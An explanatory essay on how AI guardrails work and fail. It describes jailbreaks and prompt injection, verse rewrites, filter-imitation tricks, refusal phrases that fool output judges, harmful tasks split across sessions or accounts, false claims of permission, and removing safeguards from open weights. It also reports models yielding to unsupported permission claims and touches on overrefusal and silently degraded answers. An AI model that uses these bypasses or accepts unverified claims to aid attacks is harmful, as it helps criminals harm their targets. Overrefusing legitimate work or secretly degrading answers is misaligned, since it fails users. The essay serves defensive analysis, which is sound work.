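# Why AI safety guardrails are called brittle: bypasses, overcorrection and the case for structural controls

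## What AI guardrails are and why critics call them brittle

AI guardrails are measures that companies use to stop deployed AI models from giving harmful help. Most of these models are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to reply to what a user types. Many now also run code, browse the web or send email for the user. A model that can help a programmer fix a security hole can often help a thief find one, so companies add instructions, training and filters meant to allow the first use and block the second.

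The word "guardrail" has no fixed meaning. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski use it narrowly in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, for filters around an AI system that prevent certain kinds of output. An October 2025 OpenAI document lists reasoning models as guardrails alongside blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files). IBM's *What are AI guardrails?* extends the term to keeping AI use in line with regulation and long-term business goals. This variation causes confusion, because a criticism that is fair of a keyword list may be wrong about a model trained to refuse.

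### One request from start to finish

A security engineer might ask a chatbot whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in her company's web server. Her request is dual-use, meaning the same answer would help a defender or an attacker.

A chatbot's operator puts its own text in front of the user's message before sending it to the model. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, calls this text the system prompt and describes it as application-specific instructions from the model's developer or the application's designer. It might tell the model to discuss only the company's products or to avoid giving legal advice. The model reads the system prompt along with everything else and has learned to give it more weight, but the prompt doesn't check anything itself, so it is easy to change and rather weak as a barrier.

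The input filter comes next. It is a separate and usually smaller program that assesses the request before the model answers, and it may check much more than what the engineer typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for its Claude Fable models, the checks also cover memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so a passage in an attached document can trigger a block. The filter can stop the request or hand it to a weaker model. On Fable, requests for offensive hacking techniques go to Claude Opus 4.8 and dual-use biology requests go to Opus 5, with a notice to the user. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from either Opus model.

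A company can also make an answer worse without telling the user. Anthropic planned to do this when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, for requests that seemed aimed at building rival language models. It switched to a visible downgrade after a day of protest, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* and Fortune (2026) reported.

If the filter lets the engineer's message through, the model may still decline. Developers create this trained refusal by training the model on examples of what to answer and what to turn down. The model can use the whole conversation to decide whether to refuse outright or answer only the harmless part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes a second, stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky. When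 it is on, the model turns down most of the dual-use security work it would normally do.

An output filter then checks the answer while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at Anthropic that scores the reply in small batches, always together with the request, because some replies look harmless without the question. OpenAI's version for Astra relies partly on the model's internal activity instead of its words. When that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text while a second program checks it, then either resumes the answer or stops it permanently. Simpler products replace the whole response with a warning.

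Account review happens afterwards and can catch a harmful project that a user has spread over many sessions and accounts, even if each step is permissible by itself. When an account crosses a risk threshold, automated systems and sometimes people examine it. OpenAI may then add monitoring, apply the stricter boundary, invite the user to apply for vetted access, cut off advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. The company concedes that this is "a coarse tool", and it might mistakenly restrict someone like the engineer with the web server.

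### Which stage failed

Reports of failed guardrails often leave out which of these stages failed, which matters a great deal. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, refused only 5.8% of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology. OpenAI ran the test with the model's filters off and used prompts that automated attackers had built to beat earlier models. The result measures the trained refusal under hard conditions, not how often a user of the actual product would have got the forbidden answer, because the separate filter could still have blocked answers that the model failed to refuse.

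The same care applies to harmless requests that get no answer. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) counted blocks by the filter, called Jev, separately from refusals by the model it protected. On a set of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, the filter blocked 24 and the model refused three more, so retraining the model to refuse less often would have addressed only those three. The counts can also be wrong. In a run without the filter, the study's keyword detector recorded three refusals, but one was actually a good answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

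Companies use several stages, hoping that one will catch what another misses, which is called defence in depth. How much this helps depends on whether the stages fail on the same inputs. If a trained refusal and a filter each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. If whatever fools one always fools the other, one in ten still gets through. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Attackers will still look for attacks that beat both, rather than trying them at random.

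### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A filter computes a score *s(x)* for a text *x*, usually between 0 and 1, that stands for how likely the text is to be harmful. The company picks a threshold *t*, and the system blocks the text when *s(x)* ≥ *t*. In the filter that needs the least computation among those Cunningham and colleagues describe, the score is σ(*w*·*a* + *b*). Here *a* is a list of numbers read from the model's internal activity, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant, both learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

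Training sets a filter's weights, but someone has to choose the threshold for refusing. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of one of their larger filters so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. They then measured how much protection the filter gave at that threshold.

Wherever the threshold sits, a harmful text can score below it and get through (a missed harm, or false negative), and a harmless text can score above it and be blocked (a false refusal, or false positive). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on filters for Google's models, says the rates of both errors should be minimised. If the scores stay the same, lowering the threshold reduces missed harms but increases false refusals. Some companies deliberately set it low to keep a safety margin. In its first days, Fable 5 switched to a weaker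 model when a journalist at Understanding AI asked "What is protein?", and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users before launch that its checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

Harmful requests are probably rare, so even an accurate filter can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. In a hypothetical example, 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless requests. It therefore blocks about 1,000 harmless requests. The filter classifies about 99.9% of all requests correctly, but about ten of every eleven it blocks are harmless.

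SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, measured how often OpenAI's safeguarded models missed harmful requests and refused harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, while Astra refused 82.9%, roughly halving the share missed. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. The models are different systems, so the comparison cannot show the effect of changing a single setting, but critics of tighter filters would expect a change in this direction.

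However, a filter that separates harmful from harmless text more accurately can reduce both errors. Using filters in sequence also helps. The design for Gemini has two thresholds, and only texts that score between them go to a slower, more expensive model for a decision. Cunningham and colleagues run a lightweight filter over all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total in one version, to a better one. The first filter can flag exchanges more readily because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor, and also held up better against human testers. The rate of false refusals can't exceed the rate of flags, so on this evidence a company can sometimes get a safer filter that inconveniences fewer users.

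### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is one of two easily confused kinds of attack on these systems. NIST defines it as an attack by the system's primary user meant to get around restrictions on the model's output, for instance to obtain help the model would otherwise refuse.

Prompt injection works because a model receives trusted instructions and untrusted text in one stream. NIST's definition includes a user typing the rogue instructions directly. The term more often refers to the indirect form, in which the instructions are inside something the system reads, and this form is more worrying for software that acts by itself. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's mail, and one message contains text telling the assistant to forward private files to a stranger.

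Suspending the user's account may be a sensible response to a jailbreak, but it would be absurd after an indirect injection, where the user is the victim rather than the attacker. The content also differs. An injection may tell the assistant to do something ordinary, such as send a file, so a filter that looks for dangerous subject matter may not flag it.

### The critics' three claims

Critics who call guardrails brittle mean that the guardrails work on the cases their designers had in mind but fail on cases only slightly different. *AI Guardrails Are Not Enough*, a page from the AI risk firm Luminos.AI, where Burt and his co-authors work, applies the word to topic restrictions, which get harder to define as systems become more open-ended. Critics usually present the complaint as one argument, but it contains three claims that each need their own evidence.

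One criticism is that people can bypass filters. The security firm Blue41 calls guardrails "inherently fragile" and says a resourceful attacker can defeat them with relative ease. Like Luminos.AI, Blue41 has a commercial interest in this criticism, though that is no reason to think it false. But bypasses range from a trick anyone can copy in a minute to months of expert work that yields one partial answer, and these have very different implications for safety.

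Critics also claim that correcting the filters distorts what the model does. The simplest example is false refusals, but the claim also covers answers that a company has made worse or slanted while fixing something else. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote about the original Fable 5 plan and called a model that silently becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned". *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) adds that even a guardrail that stopped every unsafe output could create risk through what it excludes. For example, a security engineer who cannot get help might leave her server unpatched.

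The critics' last claim is that AI safety should therefore rely mainly on structural controls, which are safeguards that do not depend on judging each text. Some are architectural, meaning that the system is built with limits on what it knows, can reach or can do. A travel company's assistant that can look up bookings but has no connection to the payment system cannot issue a refund, whatever anyone types. Others are organisational rules about people and institutions, like the rule that pharmacists supply certain medicines only to customers with a prescription. Burt and colleagues lean towards organisational controls and want companies to document the controls they have beyond guardrails.

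Filters could be leaky and irritating and still do better than the alternatives, or do a job the alternatives cannot, so the "therefore" in that claim does not follow. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty controls on running AI systems and lists output filtering separately from access control, permissions for an agent's actions, sandboxing (running a program where it can touch nothing else) and off-switches. Major providers already sell or use all five, so the dispute is over how much to rely on each. The paper also rates every control against twelve combinations of adversary type and skill level. Output filtering was adequate in two, partial in five and inadequate in five. Sandboxing was adequate in two, partial in five and inadequate in two, and did not apply in the other three.

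## How harmful requests get past filters

People can bypass filters in several unrelated ways, and a fix for one often does nothing for the others. A filter may react to the wording of a request instead of its meaning, or it may check the wrong piece of text. An attacker may divide a harmful project into innocent questions, or give a reason for asking that no filter can verify. If a company has published the model itself, the attacker can remove the safeguards altogether.

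### Wording and style

A keyword list is the easiest filter to fool by rewording because it detects only particular words, while the model behind it can infer the user's meaning from context without them. Attackers can also change the script, spacing or language without changing the meaning. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, conclude from such attacks that filtering by wording alone is fragile.

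Trained refusal ought to do better than a list because the model learns from many examples, but it may learn what dangerous requests usually look like rather than what makes them dangerous. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) at Icaro Lab in Italy tested this with poetry in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each one once to 25 models from nine companies. The models gave unsafe answers 62% of the time. To check whether the result depended on skilled writing, the team also had a language model turn 1,200 prompts from a standard safety benchmark into verse. The models gave unsafe answers 8% of the time to the prose originals and 43% of the time to the verse versions.

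The effect varied widely between companies. DeepSeek's models went from answering 10% of harmful requests in prose to 72% in verse, and Google's from 9% to 66%, but OpenAI's rose only from 1.8% to 8.7% and Anthropic's from 2.1% to 5.2%. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered fewer harmful requests in verse than in prose. "Universal" is therefore too strong a word for the attack. Some companies had evidently trained their models in ways that prevented most of the effect, whether or not they were targeting poetry. Smaller models often refused more than larger ones from the same company, and Bisconti and colleagues suggest this may be because the smaller models fail to decode the metaphors.

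The study provides limited evidence about real products. The researchers counted an answer as unsafe if the model went along with a harmful request, even if the answer might not have been much use to a criminal. They also tested the models at default settings and did not assess the separate filters a company may run behind them, so the figures mostly measure trained refusal.

*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a paper from the same lab, offers an explanation. General training includes a great deal of poetry, but the paper argues that safety training includes very little. A model can therefore understand a request written as a poem, but its habit of refusing, learned from plain prose, doesn't carry over. Researchers call this mismatched generalisation.

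Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, looked for the cause inside one open model, Qwen3-14B. They recorded its attention patterns, which show how much weight the model gives to each earlier word as it writes. From these they could tell poems from prose almost perfectly, but could not reliably tell which requests the model would refuse. So the model detected the poetic form, but this had little to do with whether it treated the request as harmful.

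Before studying attention patterns, the same researchers added and removed poetic devices one at a time and found that no single device caused the unsafe answers. Adding rhyme to 30 prose requests turned seven refusals into unsafe answers, but only because the rhymes had replaced the usual alarming words. Moving the harmful vocabulary from the prose versions into the poems changed the outcomes. This suggests the model's refusals depended heavily on vocabulary, though each test used only 30 pairs of prompts and nobody has shown that larger models fail for the same reason.

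Styles other than poetry can also get harmful requests past filters. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests in five other literary and scholarly styles and tested them on 31 models. Direct requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and the rewritten ones 55%. The rewritten requests succeeded least often on Anthropic's models, at 17%. The rewrites also gave the model a second task, such as interpreting a text, so style alone can't explain the whole gap.

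Attackers can always find another style after a company retrains its model on verse or theological commentary. Checking the model's replies is a more robust defense, because someone who asks in verse usually wants an answer in usable prose. Attackers have responded by getting the model to disguise its replies too, for instance with harmless names for dangerous materials. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced Anthropic's separate request and reply filters with a single filter that reads both together. Testers found 13 serious bypasses in 695,000 queries against the old pair and two in 226,000 against the new filter, about half the rate. The new filter needed about 50% more computing power.

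Disguising a harmful exchange can also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its scores fell to 32% and 49% under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the reply. The gap between those two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it implies that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

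### Filters that check the wrong text

Many filters are small language models, often called guard models. A program pastes the user's text into a prompt that describes what the filter should look for. The filter may then treat part of that text as instructions to follow rather than text to check, which is the same weakness that makes prompt injection possible.

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, an October 2026 study by the independent researcher Kanwat, showed that an attacker can get a harmful request past a filter without making the request look harmless. The attacker adds text that imitates the task given to the filter and includes a harmless sentence to assess. The filter assesses that sentence, finds nothing wrong and passes the whole message to the model, with the harmful request unaltered.

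Kanwat first tried this on Shieldstral, a filter from the French company Mistral AI, with 75 harmful requests that it normally caught. The imitation got all 75 through. A plain instruction to disregard the request got none through, so the filter was not simply following instructions. In a follow-up with 39 requests, Kanwat made the added sentence harmful too, and the filter blocked all 39. It could still recognize harmful text, but it was judging the added sentence instead of the request.

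Four other filters had related weaknesses. Each let through at least 93% of the requests it normally caught when faced with the attack that worked best on it, though not always for the same reason. One let through 41% when the attacker added harmless text with no imitation. These percentages cover only requests that a filter catches when nobody is attacking it, and Shieldstral missed about half of the harmful test items even without an attack. But Kanwat measured whether requests got past the filter, and a model could still refuse them after that.

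The repair was to retrain Shieldstral to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part would score alone. Kanwat tested the result on forms of the attack, harmless sentences and imitated questions that the training had not included. The original filter cleared 75% of the attacked inputs, while two retrained versions cleared 0.8% and 1.6%. Retraining barely changed how Shieldstral handled ordinary text, although the test was too small to rule out a modest loss. The same method had a larger side effect on another filter, Llama Guard 3, where false alarms on harmless text containing an imitation rose from 2.4% to 22.5%.

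Kanwat then ran an adaptive attack, using a search program that received the retrained filter's score after each attempt and had 300 attempts per request. It got 47 of 50 requests through, usually by arranging the added material in a way that was rare in the training examples. For 26 of those 47, the program could also get the request through by adding harmless text with no imitation. The original filter had let through 35 of 50 requests with harmless text alone, so retraining had reduced this more general weakness but not removed it. Kanwat also tried marking where the text begins and ends with special markers that no user can type. The markers had no effect by themselves, but combined with retraining they reduced the number of requests that got through from 47 to 34.

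The 1% and 47-out-of-50 figures are for different kinds of attacker. Retraining protects well against someone who reuses a known kind of trick, but poorly against someone who can watch the filter's score and keep adjusting. A company can hide its filter's scores, but anyone can download a published filter such as Shieldstral and practise on it. Kanwat advises developers to retrain their filters and never to act on a filter's verdict alone.

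A filter can also read the right text but rely on the wrong part of it. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) found that filters that check answers often take a refusal phrase as a sign that the whole answer is harmless, but an answer can decline in its first sentence and give the forbidden information in the next.

The researchers traced this to the examples filters learn from. Developers tend to collect harmless answers from models that refuse harmful requests, and harmful answers from models without safety training. In WildGuardMix, one widely used collection, none of the 10,651 refusals of harmful requests is labeled harmful. A filter trained on this collection can score well by treating any refusal as safe.

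Feng and colleagues inserted stock refusal phrases into otherwise unchanged harmful answers and tested nine filters from six families on them. The filter trained on WildGuardMix changed its verdict from harmful to harmless on 38% of the harmful answers in the main test and 59% in the worst setting. When unrelated sentences were inserted instead, it changed fewer than 1% of its verdicts. Smaller filters generally did worse than larger ones of the same family. Two filters whose training included more varied harmless answers, such as explanations of a danger or offers of other help, changed their verdicts on only about 5%, hardly more than with unrelated sentences.

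Better training data therefore seems the natural remedy. For filters already in use, the researchers found a small set of internal components associated with the shortcut and suppressed them without retraining. Across seven filters, this lowered the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the filters could still recognise real refusals. But the researchers measured those rates with three fixed phrases, so the results are weak evidence of how the filters would perform against an attacker who searches for a phrase that works.

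### Harm split into innocent parts

Someone might divide a forbidden project into ten questions, each of which a student or programmer could ask for ordinary reasons, and then assemble the answers. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. The filter correctly allows each question, and the model may not detect the project either. Judging each question more accurately on its own would not help, because the purpose appears only when the questions are taken together.

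If a harmful request is split into pieces within one message, the model has to put them together before it can answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that a filter that reads the reply as the model writes it can often catch harm that the input check missed. If the pieces are spread over many turns, the fix is to read the whole conversation.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and tested 17 monitoring set-ups on them. The best kind of monitor judged what the agent was doing rather than what people had written to it. When the attacker had split a harmful task into parts, this kind of monitor rated a harmful transcript above a harmless one about 95% of the time. Monitors that looked for harmful content also did well on split tasks, but they performed close to chance on prompt injections.

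The same monitors were poor at raising the alarm at the right time. In one transcript, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails stolen data to the attacker at message 68. There was no evidence to justify an alarm at message 1, and by message 71 the theft had already happened. Pramod and colleagues credited a monitor only if its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the project. Every monitor did badly on split tasks by that measure. Their benchmark also lets a monitor flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, far too many for a public chatbot.

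An attacker can avoid all of this by starting a new conversation for each piece. Two August 2026 papers propose fixes. *Magnet* tracks the capabilities a user accumulates across sessions, and *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* retrieves related earlier questions before the filter judges a new one. Both need a way to tell which earlier questions belong together, and an attacker with several accounts can make that very hard.

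Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that even a clever filter cannot always tell an attack from innocent use. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful project. The accounts might belong to three strangers who never meet, or to one person who combines the answers on a private computer. The company sees the same requests, accounts and timing in both cases, so any rule that uses only this information must either let the attacker finish or block three innocent people.

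The company has an advantage in one situation, when honest users who need those pieces have long-standing accounts and the attacker uses new ones. It can then treat new accounts with more suspicion. This works against an attacker who follows a fixed plan and tries once, but it stops working when the attacker can retry and learn from which requests go through.

To test the theory, Sun and colleagues chose 91 programming-style tasks that models refuse when asked directly but that divide neatly into permissible pieces. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten defences they tried stopped the attacks within those limits. Some dangerous projects presumably don't divide this way, because one indispensable step reveals the purpose. For projects that do, Sun and colleagues conclude that a company needs something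 beyond the text, such as a reliable way to link accounts to people, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how users combine the answers.

### Claims that nobody can check

A security engineer who asks about a flaw in her company's web server may say that she has permission to test it. An attacker could type the same sentence. The filter and the model can both interpret the sentence correctly, but they can't tell from the text whether the person who wrote it has permission.

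Real attackers seem to rely a good deal on claiming permission. Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, collected prompt logs from the computers of people who had used AI coding assistants for hacking and fraud. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had exposed these files by accident and had mostly used closed models, which people can reach only through a company's service. Talos reported in *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) that it found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied.

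Users most often claimed that they owned the equipment, or that the work was for a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Other users split their projects across sessions and files or described hostile actions in neutral words. Some wrote a general approval into the notes an assistant keeps between sessions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* mentions a fraud operator whose stored approval affected every later conversation.

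The models sometimes objected, but not consistently. Several asked for written proof of authorisation, and some would look for a flaw but refused to exploit it. In one conversation a model accepted a bare claim of ownership, though another model, or the same one on another day, might have asked for documents. One model withdrew a well-founded objection after a single unsupported claim, then added a justification the user had not offered. Another began to object only after it had built most of the tool.

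The logs are unusually direct evidence of what criminals do, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate. They come from people careless enough to leave their files exposed, and anyone who gave up after a refusal would have left little to find. Even with the complete logs, Cisco Talos had trouble telling some attackers from legitimate testers. That distinction is harder for a filter to make, because it has to decide within a second or so.

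Some companies appear to leave this gap open on purpose. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes how the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack a network by saying the attack was a test of the network's defences. LayerX told Anthropic about the gap, but it was still there weeks later. The report notes that closing it might also stop companies from testing their own networks. Anthropic responded to such findings by saying that it uses several layers of protection and that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others."

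That answer is reasonable for a trick that exploits a quirk of one filter, but less convincing for a false claim of permission, because every layer that reads the conversation gets the same claim. Retraining can make a model more or less likely to accept such claims, but it can't reveal which users are honest. Reading the whole conversation helps when users contradict themselves, as some in the Talos logs did. An output filter can block certain material whatever the stated purpose, but then the engineer can't get it either. Account review is more likely to work because it can cover weeks of a user's activity, and Anthropic says it found a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign this way. By then the hackers had already tried to get into about 30 companies and government agencies. To check a claim before answering, a company needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified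 identity or a contract.

### Safeguards removed from published models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. Some companies publish them, so anyone can run the model on their own computer. The company's separate filters are not included unless the user installs them, so requests may go unfiltered. The model has still been trained to refuse harmful requests, but a user can remove much of that tendency by training the model a little further or editing its weights, and the model keeps its knowledge.

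People who want such a model can download one instead of doing this work themselves. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and found 12,360 repositories connected with the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models and 8,164 held compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. The study also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. The Hugging Face figures count repositories rather than distinct models, and a language model classified the repositories, so the figures are a rough measure of how easy these models are to find.

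A filter on a strong closed model can still limit what attackers can do if the uncensored alternatives are weaker. One attacker in the Talos logs spent a long time arguing with a model that kept refusing, then switched to an uncensored version, which complied. Yet most of the hackers in those logs used closed models, perhaps because these were more capable or more convenient.

Users can run a published model on their own computers and switch off any safeguard that reads the whole conversation or filters the output. Developers have therefore tried to build safeguards into the weights that survive further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for making a finished model unlearn dangerous material withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Even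 resistance to thousands of steps might not be much of an obstacle, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

These methods often hide dangerous knowledge without removing it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that attackers could recover the knowledge without further training, and proposed a partial fix. Leaving the material out of the original training data works better. The Singapore document cites an experiment in which a model trained without texts on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models with safeguards added after training. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a capable model can also use information it never learned if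 the user puts it in the prompt. An attacker who has the missing documents could give them to the model and ask for help with the rest.

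## What bypass tests have measured

Headlines about broken guardrails often don't distinguish between three measurements. The first is the success rate per attempt, the share of tries that obtain the forbidden result. The second is success after many attempts, which counts a guardrail as beaten if any try works. The third, and the one people care about most, is real harm, meaning damage that someone does with the model's help and could not have done as easily without it. A guardrail can fail on only 1% of attempts while almost everyone who keeps trying still gets past it, and neither success rate measures how much harm follows.

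### Why fixed lists of attacks mislead

The simplest test of a guardrail is to run a published list of attacks with the guardrail off, run it again with the guardrail on, and report the difference. These lists become outdated. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) had to set aside two popular collections because their attacks succeeded only 0.7% and 2.2% of the time without any added defence, which left almost nothing for a defence to improve.

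Testing with a list of prompts also leaves out what a person can do after a refusal, such as rewording the request and trying again. Bayoumi and colleagues measured how much such retrying matters on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They sent each model 300 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, once each. Then they gave the same requests as goals to a second language model, which wrote its own prompts, read the replies and revised, with up to ten attempts per goal.

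Two of the defences compared work by adding instructions. The self-reminder puts a note after the user's message telling the model to decline harmful requests. Spotlighting marks off the user's text and tells the model to treat it as data. On Llama, the fixed list showed no clear difference between them, with attacks succeeding 8.0% of the time against the self-reminder and 7.0% against spotlighting. With ten attempts, the rates were 16.3% and 31.3%. Someone choosing from the fixed-list results could reasonably have picked spotlighting, even though attacks succeeded against it about twice as often when given ten attempts.

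Fixed lists can also make attacks look more effective than they are, because researchers often test a jailbreak on a model with no filters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran ten known attack methods against models with filters on both the request and the reply. Nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter. One attack got Mistral-7B to answer 99% of the harmful requests, but on average only 4% of its attempts got past the filters.

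That is good news about copied attacks, but those attacks were designed to work against the models, not these filters. Counting an attack as caught if at least one filter flags it is also a generous standard, since a company that ran every available filter would get all their false alarms too.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence they target. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Three add or rearrange instructions, three retrain the model, four are filters, and two hide a test signal from the attacker and treat any disturbance of it as a sign of attack.

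The researchers used four kinds of attacker, all of which repeat the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping what worked and changing it:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internal calculations to find word changes that make the forbidden answer more likely. The researchers consider it unreliable for text.
- A reinforcement learning attack trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it as it gets closer. It had five tries in each session and 32 sessions for each target.
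- A search attack keeps a pool of candidate texts and has a language model alter the most promising ones, for up to 800 queries.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers tested each defence with the attacks they expected to work best on it, not with all four. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

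Defenses based on instructions or retraining did badly. Attacks from a standard list succeeded against spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against Circuit Breakers, another retraining method, on every HarmBench request. Nasr and colleagues compare this with older work on image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against new ones.

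Keeping a defence's design secret helped a little. MELON, one of the defences with a hidden signal, runs the AI agent a second time on a dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. The search attack beat it 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know how it worked and 95% of the time when they had a full description.

The researchers gave the search program each filter's score and verdict after every attempt. The tests used prompt injection, so an attack succeeded if an AI agent doing office work or booking travel carried out the planted instruction. The table gives the results for two of the models behind the filters.

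| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: median queries | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search attack | GPT-5 Mini: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
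| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no filter, so a test that used only this attack would have given every filter a perfect score, whether or not the filter worked. The search attack succeeded less often on GPT-5 Mini than the headline figure of 90% suggests, mainly because the model itself was more resistant. PromptGuard made no difference to the search attack's success on that model.

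The filters did make attackers work harder. On Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 with no filter to 46 with PIGuard, not counting searches that ended without a success. But a program can send 46 queries very quickly. PIGuard also interfered with ordinary use, cutting the share of normal tasks that the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, so a filter could hardly flag them without also flagging real notes. Nasr and colleagues conclude that stacking more filters of this kind does not fix the problem. They still recommend filters as a limited part of a defence because filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

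In the human competition, the success rate depended heavily on whether it was counted per target or per submission. People and the search program both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search program succeeded on 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. Yet most single submissions failed. Against MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions worked, and the rates in other challenges ranged from nearly zero to 44%.

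Those rates per submission are rather poor evidence of how well the defences work, because they mix experts with beginners and people who sent the same text repeatedly. For example, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 23.8% of the time with PromptGuard running and 9.3% without it, although the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

The study supports only limited conclusions about guardrails in general. Ten of the 12 defences it tested were meant to stop prompt injection, and only two to stop users from obtaining harmful content. The researchers skipped designs in which an agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of their attacks could not have worked on those. Following the custom in computer security, they tested whether each defence would hold against an attacker with plenty of computing power. They say they did not try to measure how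 hard each one was to break. Whether a defence holds against such an attacker is the right question for encryption, but a filter that deters only people with little skill or patience may still be worth having.

### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For an attack that works 1% of the time, 100 attempts give a 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, chance of success, and 300 attempts give about 95%. If a better filter cuts the rate to 0.1%, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has about a 63% chance of success.

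A company can also limit *n*. If it suspends an account after ten attempts, an attacker using a method that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of success before losing the account. With ten accounts, the attacker's chance of success goes back up to 63%.

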